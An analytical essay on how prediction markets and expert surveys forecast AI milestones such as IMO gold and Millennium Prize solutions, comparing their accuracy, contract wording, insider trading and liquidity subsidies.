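AI laboratories have used problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students, to test their systems' reasoning. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on Saturday 19 July 2025, and Google followed on Monday (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Both companies' systems scored 35 out of 42 by solving the same five of the six problems.

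Polymarket had a contract on whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of 2025. The contract had 929 traders and about $1 million in volume, according to Struct, a website that tracks trades on Polymarket, yet Yes last traded at 0.1 cents.

Traders knew the news, but the contract's Yes shares paid out only if one of two named sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. A company's score on the IMO problems did not count by itself. Near the end, one trader repeatedly bought 100 No shares at 99.9 cents, risking $99.90 each time to make 10 cents. The final price was probably accurate for the contract, but it was completely wrong as an estimate of the chance that AI had reached gold-medal standard.

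Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar rule, which relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the other prize. The market's volume was $88,019 around April 2025.

The rules of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* were much closer to what most people would understand by the question. The market accepted a gold-medal score under the human time limits if reliable publications reported it within a month of the contest. In one snapshot before it closed, it stood at 69%, with 142 traders and a volume of 110,000 mana. Comparing that price with Polymarket's would mostly measure the difference in rules.

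Even the looser wording led to disputes. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* covered models that the public could already use. After the contest, traders argued about whether such a model could still reach a gold-medal score with clever instructions. The creator, worried that people who already knew the solutions would put them in the instructions, proposed testing the same instructions on the 2026 problems and offered to pay Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if the method worked there too.

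Polymarket reused the two sources for its 2026 contract. Around June 2026, Yes traded at 82 cents. The contract then had 99 traders, about $6,000 in volume and $1,596 of liquidity, according to Struct. By about August, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) showed 22%, a fall of 60 points on about $4,000 of trading, which brought the total volume to $10,014.

The price may have fallen because traders realised that the two sources would again fail to certify a winner. Traders are unlikely to have become so much more pessimistic about AI's mathematical ability, since two companies had already reached gold-medal standard a year earlier. But the fall is weak evidence of what traders in general had learned, because one or two people could have caused it in a market this small.

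### Contracts on the Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In about July 2025, one Manifold user had three markets open on when AI would solve one of them. They were *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* The last two titles differ only in capitalization. A fourth Manifold market, *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, had a later deadline and somewhat stricter rules.

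| Market | Chance of an AI solution | Traders | Volume in mana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, before 2030 | 31% | 173 | 66,000 |
| Year ranges up to 2099 | 55% for 2025–2029 | 46 | 2,400 |
| Year ranges up to 2050 | 31% for 2025–2029 | 53 | 10,000 |
| Yes/no, before 2032 | 35% | 11 | 839 |

The first three markets covered essentially the same question about the years before 2030, but the one with the lowest volume had a price 24 points higher than the other two. In principle, a trader could buy Yes at 0.31 in the first market and bet against 2025–2029 at 0.45 in the second. The pair costs 0.76 and pays 1 whatever happens, provided both markets resolve the same way.

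That is a gain of 32%, but the trader might have to wait until the end of 2029, which would make it about 6% a year. The trader's purchases would also move both prices and shrink the gain. On Manifold, where people hope to multiply their mana within weeks, few would make this trade. The prices of two copies of a question can therefore differ for a long time even if every trader is rational.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". The equations are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, credited the company's AI agents. TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that, a day after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted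 the proof and two mathematicians were disputing the credit.

Kalshi's contract depends on the prize itself. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed these chances in about June 2026, three months before the announcement:

| Prize awarded before | Price |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% |
| 2028 | 13% |
| 2029 | 33% |
| 2030 | 38% |
| 2035 | 58% |

Subtracting neighbouring prices gives a 20% chance of an award in 2028 but only a 5% chance in 2029. There is no obvious reason for an award to be four times as likely in one year as in the next. Each deadline has its own order book, and thin trading in one of them is a more plausible explanation than a shared belief about 2028.

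The OpenAI proof should have had little effect on the nearest deadlines. The contract pays only when Clay officially announces an award, and Clay's rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years before the institute considers it. It would therefore have been correct for the price of an award before 2027 to stay near 3%. The proof mattered much more for the 2030 and 2035 deadlines.

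Another clause makes even those prices hard to interpret. The contract requires a positive proof of the problem "as originally stated" and generally excludes counterexamples and disproofs. A proof of blow-up could be excluded as a counterexample to the idea that fluid flow always stays smooth, even though Clay's official statement of the problem accepts a proof of either smoothness or blow-up. Traders therefore have to estimate both whether Clay will pay and how Kalshi would apply its clause.

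Manifold's questions about AI solutions depend instead on how much humans may contribute. In the comments on one such market, a trader asked what would happen if AI played a major role but the prize went to a human who had used it. Another answered that a human could not provide any part of the solution. Under that reading, the outcome could depend on a dispute about who supplied the key idea, however quickly traders had read the news.

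The exchanges also differ in who settles such disputes. According to *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi's staff decide, while Polymarket relies on votes by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters in the minority lose some of their UMA to the majority, so each has a reason to vote for whatever they expect the majority to choose, which is usually the correct answer. In the one case Alexander considers a real failure, a group of Yes holders swung the vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. Two minutes before voting closed, a Polymarket employee said the answer should be No. Voters had too little time to switch, so Polymarket changed its own opinion to Yes.

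A contract on a very unlikely AI catastrophe can also trade above zero because it might be resolved incorrectly, as commenters suggested about the contract on Christ's return.

### Trading on inside information

Wording matters less for a contract on whether a laboratory will release a model on Thursday, but some of the laboratory's staff may know the answer. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket account that correctly answered 22 of 23 questions about the year's top Google searches and made about $1 million. Alexander concludes that the trader must work at Google. An employee of an AI laboratory who knows when a model will come out could make money in the same way.

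Alexander argues that insider trades are bad for other traders but good for readers, because they make prices more accurate. A price that rises from 10% to 70% the day before a release may reflect inside information rather than overreaction. But an early jump doesn't prove that an insider was trading. Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, one trader raised the eventual winner's price from 4% to 73%. According to one account, based on a claimed interview, the trader may have found a draft of the announcement on the prize's website.

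Thin markets give insiders little reason to risk trading on what they know. Traders once suspected President Trump's press secretary of ending a briefing early to win a Kalshi bet, but she could have made only about $4,000, which is hardly worth risking her job. In early November, an Anthropic employee who knew the IPO date would have faced a similar choice. The 19 November contract offered Yes at 24 cents, but its total volume since opening was only $15,474. The price stood at 23%, so either no one who knew the date had traded much or Anthropic had not yet fixed it. Low volume therefore protects ordinary traders from insiders but also keeps the insiders' knowledge out of the price.

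Senior staff can also decide the outcome themselves. At the end of an investor call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. Armstrong was joking, and the market was worth only about $50,000.

A contract on whether a laboratory will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, would have the same weakness. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the laboratory's executives could settle the contract with one sentence in a press release. The price could double because traders heard that an executive was planning a bold speech, even if the models had not improved. It could also stay low while the models improved rapidly, if traders expected the company's lawyers to avoid the term.

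## Market prices against surveys of forecasters

Surveys avoid some of the problems of thin markets, but researchers need to compare survey and market forecasts of the same events over the same period to find out whether surveys are also more accurate.

### Matched questions

An early comparison covered 64 yes/no questions that a Manifold user had copied from Metaculus with a bot. The analyst averaged each site's Brier score over the time both versions were open. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions.

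Metaculus's lead over Manifold is unlikely to be luck, though the statistical tests assumed the questions were independent and many concerned the war in Ukraine. Selection bias is a bigger concern, because the bot's owner chose the questions by personal preference and all of them came from Metaculus, so they suited its users' interests. The analyst also worked for Metaculus. Metaculus had far more forecasters on these questions, which may explain its lead, but Manifold didn't visibly do better on the questions where it had more activity.

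Rasooly and Rozzi call Manifold's Brier scores comparable to Metaculus's but slightly worse. They also mention a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which Manifold beat more traditional prediction markets.

The website Brier.fyi has since made a larger comparison, scoring markets on the same question across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. *Calibration City*, by the site's creator, wasabipesto, reports that no platform was best on every topic across 931 linked markets. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, and Manifold ranked low. Metaculus did best on science, the topic closest to AI. Ryan Kidd, one of the project's donors, worried that a record built on short-term questions might not carry over to the long-range AI questions he cared about most.

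Finding questions with matching rules on several platforms is slow. *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* had found 43 such questions on Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, but its results were withheld while the data were checked for errors.

Superforecasters did better than Polymarket on interest rates in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, where Karvetski compared daily forecasts for 25 meetings of four central banks. Superforecasters scored 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 (lower is better), or 0.102 and 0.126 when each meeting counted equally. The evidence is limited because the 1,756 daily forecasts covered only 25 outcomes. The superforecasters could also look up Polymarket's price before answering. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

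*The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that prices closely matched outcome frequencies, even early on. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the study also found consistent over- or underestimation in some highly consequential areas. Pooled calibration can't show which platform would have done better on the same question.

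Metaculus scored its own forecasts on 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI alone, a different set from the 64 above. Its median-based forecasts scored 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Critics had called 0.207 close to chance, but Metaculus staff calculated that even perfectly calibrated forecasts of these questions would score worse than that nearly a quarter of the time.

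Early prices in Manifold's AI markets scored about 0.181, compared with 0.207 for the other site (lower is better). Always forecasting the base rate in those Manifold markets would have scored 0.217. Because the two sites' questions differ, these scores can't show which site is better at forecasting AI.

### The 2022 tournament and its AI questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened in AI, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

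| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. One reason may be that experts also expected faster progress in green technology, which didn't happen. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in general.

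Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

### A market price from the same year

The Olympiad question also had a market, which Austin Chen opened on Manifold. It was based on a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads up to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

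One trader soon bet the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the bet was a bargain but expected it mainly to lock up mana for years. The tournament's forecasts came a few months later and were far lower. AI has since reached gold-medal standard, so the squared error is 0.36 for the market's 40%, 0.84 for the experts' 8.6% and 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%.

An untouched default price of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all three, so the market's better score does not show that it was better informed. If other traders had been willing to tie up their mana and had pushed the market down to Christiano's 8%, the price would have reflected informed opinion better but ended up further from the outcome. A distortion towards 50% makes forecasts more accurate whenever informed people are too sceptical about an event that then happens.

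*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a heavily traded market by Manifold's standards, with about 2,900 traders and a volume of 5 million mana by 12 July 2025. Its price was 45% on that date and jumped to 93% after OpenAI announced its gold-medal score a week later.

The market's title gave the end of 2025 as the deadline, but Christiano's terms required an AI built before that summer's contest, and traders had to decide which applied. Christiano wrote that the later deadline would have raised his estimate only from 8% to about 10%, so this ambiguity explains little of the gap between the market and the survey. Polymarket's stricter rules made a much larger difference. No AI won gold in 2025 under those rules, so the superforecasters' 2.3% would have been an excellent forecast.

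The Olympiad result could also be scored only because AI succeeded. The tournament asked in which year AI would win gold, so the question would otherwise still be open. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examines this problem in Metaculus data from August 2024. Of 2,018 events with known outcomes, 35 (1.7%) had scheduled resolution dates that were still in the future. As with Manifold's long-term questions, including such early resolutions makes forecasters look too sceptical. Those 35 events visibly changed the calibration curve. The three benchmark results don't have this problem, because the institute could have scored them whether they were high or low.

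### Early tests of the expert panel

In June 2025 the institute started a recurring survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Roughly once a month, the organisers send questions to 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most of the questions resolve in 2030 or later, but a few can already be checked against events.

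One survey question concerned a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

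AI also advanced faster in mathematics than the panel expected. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions in August and September, including one on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, and the news site Aigazine reports the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof about a year after the survey.

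These cases add to the evidence that skilled forecasters underestimate AI progress, but they came to light early because progress was fast. The panel may have overestimated progress on other questions for 2030, which nobody can score yet.

### Market and survey figures side by side

Manifold users have copied some of the panel's questions, including *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* and *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. These are the closest matches in wording. The table also includes looser matches and some risk questions for which it gives only survey figures.

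| Event | Market price | Size of market | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030 | Manifold 31%, July 2025 | 173 traders, 66,000 mana | Experts 20%, Aug–Sept 2025; substantial help counts |
| Next Millennium Prize awarded before 2035 | Kalshi 58%, June 2026 | Not reported | Experts 60%, Aug–Sept 2025, for AI solving or helping by 2040 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2027 | Manifold, median about 10%, after the panel's 2025 results | 15 traders, 1,753 mana | Experts 8%, 2025 |
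| The same share in 2030 | Manifold, median about 24%, after the panel's 2025 results | 5 traders, 805 mana | Experts 18%, 2025 |
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | – | – | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35%, May–June 2026 |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | – | – | Experts 2%, May–June 2026 |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030 | – | – | Experts and superforecasters 50%, May–June 2026 |

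In the first row, the panel counted substantial help as well as a full solution, so the survey figure should have been higher than the market's. Instead, the market was 11 points higher. Lock-up alone could explain this gap. A trader who agreed with the panel's 20% could buy No at 0.69 for an expected payout of 0.80, but that is a return of about 3% a year until the end of 2029, too little to attract many Manifold users. Manifold's traders may also expect more of AI than economists and policy researchers do. Both figures now look too low, though the market's was closer.

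The forecasts in the second row nearly agree, but they are about different events. A human could win the prize without AI, and Clay's waiting period could delay an award for years after AI solves a problem.

The two markets on work hours divide the possible answers into ranges, and the medians in the table come from interpolating within those ranges. For 2027, the market and the panel almost agree, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the market's description includes the panel's 8%.

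Thin trading probably contributes to the wider gap for 2030. If the market's eleven answers had all stayed at the equal starting price of about 9%, the median would be between 25% and 30%. The actual median is 24%, between that range and the panel's 18%. However, somebody evidently bet on fast adoption, since "Other", which presumably covers anything above 50%, had risen to 20%. With five traders, this could be one person's opinion.

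The catastrophe question would take so long to resolve that a market on it would be hard to interpret at almost any price. If positions earned no interest, traders who agreed with the panel's 2% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere would have no reason to buy No and hold it unless Yes was priced above about 62%. A survey avoids this problem because a forecaster who believes 2% can simply report it.

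The panel can also separate how fast AI will progress from how dangerous a given pace would be, which a single price would combine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A market price might double because traders expected faster progress, even if none of them thought fast progress was more dangerous than before.

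The smaller harm event would suit a market better. Experts gave it a 62% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 15% chance by 2031. A contract with that deadline would resolve soon enough for researchers to check the market against the survey.

### How surveys go wrong

Survey forecasts become outdated. The tournament's participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The expert panel answers questions nearly every month, but most of the questions are new, so most existing forecasts aren't updated monthly. The institute first repeated a question after nine months, asking again how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters went from 7.50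 to 7.89.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to fill such gaps with AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which a group of language models updates risk estimates in near real time.

Wording can mislead readers of a survey as easily as it misleads traders. The panel's median year for AGI is 2050, but the question told experts to assume that AGI would arrive before 2100. They gave that an 80% chance, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. That figure is approximate because the medians of two separate questions don't have to combine exactly. The survey also uses a strict definition, under which AGI counts only once more than half the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms highly skilled professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

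An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, and the institute corrected the wording.

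A scenario's expected share of the vote can differ greatly from its chance of winning. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23% but give it no chance of winning, because one of the other two scenarios would have to get at least 38.5%. Another expert might expect the panel to agree almost unanimously in 2030 but not know on which scenario. If that expert thought the rapid scenario had a 23% chance of being the unanimous choice, they would also answer 23%.

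Rewards for accuracy can distort forecasts when the date of resolution depends on the outcome. Suppose a Metaculus user thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone within ten years, probably in about two years if it does. A Yes would bring points about eight years sooner than a No. Metaculus awards points based on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. If the user discounts future points by 5% a year, a forecast of 27% maximises the expected value of those points.

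*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) tests for this bias by comparing calibration on Metaculus questions that resolve on a fixed date and those that can resolve early. The comparison assumes that the two kinds of question are otherwise alike. AI milestones rarely have scheduled dates, which alone may make them harder to forecast.

An unpaid survey avoids that incentive but gives participants little reason to work hard on an answer. Nobody can reward participants for accuracy about an event in 2100 soon enough to motivate them. Organisers also cannot use short-term results to identify the best judges of long-term risk. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

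Survey results therefore depend heavily on who takes part. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have differed from those who left. In a later project with 22 participants, a group of concerned experts put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers had recruited people who disagreed, so neither figure represents experts or superforecasters in general, but the gap shows how far a median could move if the mix of participants changed.

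### Whether forecasters improve on a price they can see

Forecasters often know the market price when they answer. ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill run by the Forecasting Research Institute, can be used to check whether their answers add information beyond that price. Half of its questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting site. Participants in the main test see the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own is due.

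In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

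The expert panel had expected this to take longer. In early 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many participants thought the test favoured AI. The superforecasters answered the benchmark's questions only once, in July 2024, while developers keep entering new systems on newer questions. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

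A group can forecast as well as superforecasters without either group beating the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared participants with the market by subtracting the market's Brier score from each participant's score on the same questions, so a negative result means the participant beat the market.

| Participant | Difference from the market | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
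| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None, including the two in the table, did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which people singled out because it had ranked so high on the same benchmark.

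The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 resolved questions, a 17% improvement on the market's 0.1003. They evidently used the market price as a starting point. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Anchoring on a price can thus help forecasters if the price is informative and they know when to depart from it.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was harder to beat because it reflected ten more days of news. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the one participants saw scored 0.0843. Some of the 442 may have improved on the price they were shown and still lost to the newer one. Dominus estimates that 75% of entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the price they were given.

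The institute also ran its own AI models on identical questions with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.93, so the models' adjustments to it made the forecasts worse on average.

These results pool all subjects, and half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, so they don't show how forecasters use the price of a thin AI market. Forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. A neglected market still at its default price would be in that range, but so would a busy market on an evenly balanced question. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could show some forecasters randomly altered prices and measure how far their answers moved toward those prices.

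ForecastBench also uses a default value, filling in missing forecasts as 50%. Entries can omit up to 5% of the questions and still appear on the leaderboard. If an entry omitted the full 5%, all on very unlikely events that didn't occur, the default would worsen its Brier score by about 0.0125, nearly three quarters of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

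## Subsidies, interest payments and automated traders

Survey organisers sometimes pay forecasters for their answers, whereas the sponsor of a prediction market pays by losing money to traders with better information than the current price reflects. According to *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade*, this subsidy gives the first trader a reason to take part and guarantees that later traders can always buy or sell.

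### What the sponsor pays for

An LMSR sponsor loses most when traders have pushed the price all the way to the correct outcome by the time the market closes. If the outcome that occurs had a starting probability of $p_0$, the loss is then

$$b\,\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The table gives this loss for *b* = 100.

| Starting price of Yes | Event fails | Event happens | Average if the true chance is 2% | Average if it is 20% |
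|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 2% | 2 | 391 | 10 | 80 |

Opening at 2% is cheaper on average as long as the true chance is below about 17%, but a Yes resolution costs the sponsor 391 instead of 69. A sponsor who funds a hundred unrelated questions, each with a true chance of 2%, can expect two to resolve to Yes and would still spend about 980 in total instead of 6,930. A fund that backs a hundred questions on AI disasters has less protection, because one bad year could make many of them resolve to Yes together.

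When a market opens at 50%, most of the subsidy pays traders to correct the starting price. If they first lower it to 2%, and 2% is right, that correction costs the sponsor 59.5 on average. Rewarding traders for everything they learn between then and the resolution costs another 9.8. About 86% of the subsidy therefore pays for the information that the event is unlikely, which the sponsor might have learned for free from a published survey. For the same average cost, a sponsor who opened the market at 2% could set *b* to 700, making the price seven times as expensive to move, but the loss if the event happened would then be about 2,740.

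### Liquidity that grows, and market makers that learn

With a fixed *b*, the sponsor has to guess in advance how many people will trade. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) instead made *b* a constant fraction α of all the shares that traders have bought:

$$b = \alpha\,(q_Y + q_N)$$

With α = 0.05, *b* is 20 after 400 shares and 1,000 after 20,000. The sponsor has to supply some opening liquidity, usually by counting a few shares as already sold.

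Under this design, early traders can correct a poor starting price cheaply. But if many early traders are wrong, the price they set becomes expensive to correct. A question with no traders gets no extra liquidity.

Traders pay for part of the liquidity through a charge built into the prices. At α = 0.05, Yes and No each cost 53.5 cents in an evenly balanced market, so the pair costs $1.07. Anyone whose estimate lies between 46.5 and 53.5% has no reason to trade. Near 2%, this range narrows to about 1.5 to 2.5%. Li and Vaughan, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, use the size of the range to measure how much information the market loses.

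The charge can give the market maker a profit whichever outcome occurs, but Li and Vaughan show that this requires enough trading and enough disagreement among traders. The sponsor of an AI market with little trading should therefore still expect to lose money.

Another design treats each trade as evidence about the contract's value. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) describes a market maker that keeps a probability distribution over that value, updates it after each trade, and quotes a wider spread when the distribution is wider. If the operator starts it with a wide distribution, a few trades in the same direction should be enough to move the price far from 50%.

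Researchers compared a learning market maker with LMSR by having people watch a point move randomly around a screen and bet on its horizontal and vertical movements in two simultaneous markets. Each market maker ran one of the markets, so both faced the same traders. At equal liquidity, the learning market maker had steadier prices and smaller expected losses.

Unlike an LMSR sponsor, though, its operator has no upper limit on losses, which is awkward for a foundation with a fixed grant. An earlier version's estimates also became overconfident after a quiet period, and the time it needed to adjust to a second shock grew exponentially with how long the quiet period lasted. Brahma and colleagues fixed this by having the program check whether recent trades were surprising, but in an AI market with three trades a month, it would have few recent trades to check.

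### Manifold's pools and bonuses

On Manifold, the question's creator pays most of the initial subsidy through the creation fee and gets back whatever remains in the pool at resolution, according to Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?*. Suppose a market opens at 50% with 50 mana in the pool, traders lower the price to 2%, and the event doesn't happen. Under the constant-product rule, the creator gets back about 7 mana. The creator would have gotten back all 50 if the market had opened and stayed at 2%.

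Manifold also pays creators for attracting traders. Its undated *Guidance for running a market* lists 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders and 1 mana for each later one, plus 20 mana of liquidity from the site. Another undated Manifold page caps the 5-mana bonus at 100 traders instead. Under either rule, nine traders bring the creator 45 mana, which covers the 43 lost in the example. Creators therefore have little financial reason to avoid carelessly starting a market at 50%, and an obviously wrong price might even attract more traders.

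The bonuses go mainly to questions that people already want to bet on. Manifold once limited them to markets with a "Subsidized" status, but dropped that status in 2024, according to *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* (2025). Paying the daily betting bonus only for trades in markets with fewer than ten traders would help neglected questions more directly. Traders in *Will Manifold Introduce an Incentive for Trading on Markets with Few Traders?* gave this proposal an 8% chance of adoption.

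Any user can also add mana to a pool later. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, some people used to add a subsidy, trade, and then withdraw the subsidy. Manifold now forbids withdrawals and adds the mana slowly at random times. A donor who wants to help a neglected AI question should correct its price before adding a subsidy.

### Payments for posting offers

Polymarket and Kalshi have no pool to fill, so they pay people to post offers and leave them standing. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each offer earns points in proportion to its size and to

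$$\left(\frac{v-s}{v}\right)^2$$

where *s* is its distance from the midpoint and *v* is the largest distance that qualifies. If *v* is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent away earns four times as many points per share as one 2 cents away. Polymarket samples the order book once a minute and divides each market's daily reward according to the points.

This rewards offers close to the current price, whether or not that price is sensible. If an AI contract worth 3 cents is priced at 12 cents, people earn the most by posting offers around 12 cents. Their offers make the price more expensive to correct, but they also let a better-informed trader sell more Yes shares at a good price. The net effect could be to speed up or slow down the correction of a poor starting price.

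When an event is unlikely enough that the midpoint is below 10 cents, Polymarket rewards only traders who post offers on both sides. A trader who thinks a 3% contract is overpriced and only offers to sell Yes earns no reward. Between 10 and 90 cents, one-sided offers still count at a third of the usual rate.

Kalshi's Liquidity Incentive Program pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day and is due to end on 1 January 2027. It pays only for moments when both sides of the order book reach a target size, which Kalshi sets between 100 and 20,000 contracts. If the target is 1,000 on a 3-cent contract, a lone participant could meet it by bidding 2 cents for 1,000 Yes contracts and 96 cents for 1,000 No contracts, which would tie up $980. In a busy market, other people's orders supply most of the target.

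AI questions are eligible for rewards on both exchanges, but most of the known reward money has gone to other topics. In March 2026 Polymarket announced more than $2 million in rewards for college basketball, at a rate of $60,000 a day for each game's main contract during play. Most markets with rewards get $1 to $50 a day, according to the website 0xinsider. Even $10 a day adds up to $14,600 over four years, and the added depth isn't secured beyond the payments, since people can withdraw their offers when the rewards stop.

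Kalshi also signs contracts with firms that promise to keep offers posted in particular groups of markets. In June 2026, the groups in its *Liquidity Provider Program* included weather, oil, cryptocurrencies, music streams and phrases Donald Trump might say, but no group concerned AI.

Polymarket's other scheme, described in its *Maker Rebates*, returns part of the trading fees to people whose offers get filled. Since November 2026, standard rebates have required at least $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days. A large trading firm can reach that total across many markets, but a contract that nobody trades generates no fees to share. The fees also discourage traders from correcting small pricing errors. Polymarket multiplies its 5% rate for Tech contracts by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the contract's price. If a 3-cent contract has a true chance of 2%, someone who accepts an offer to bet against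 it loses about 15% of the expected profit to the fee.

An exchange could attract more offers by promising to cover the losses of whoever posts them, but US regulators are wary of this. In August 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned exchanges that guaranteed profits and unlimited rebates can encourage artificial trading. According to *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026), an exchange must also make a new filing when it materially changes a scheme's terms or the products it covers. That would slow down setting up special terms for a few AI questions.

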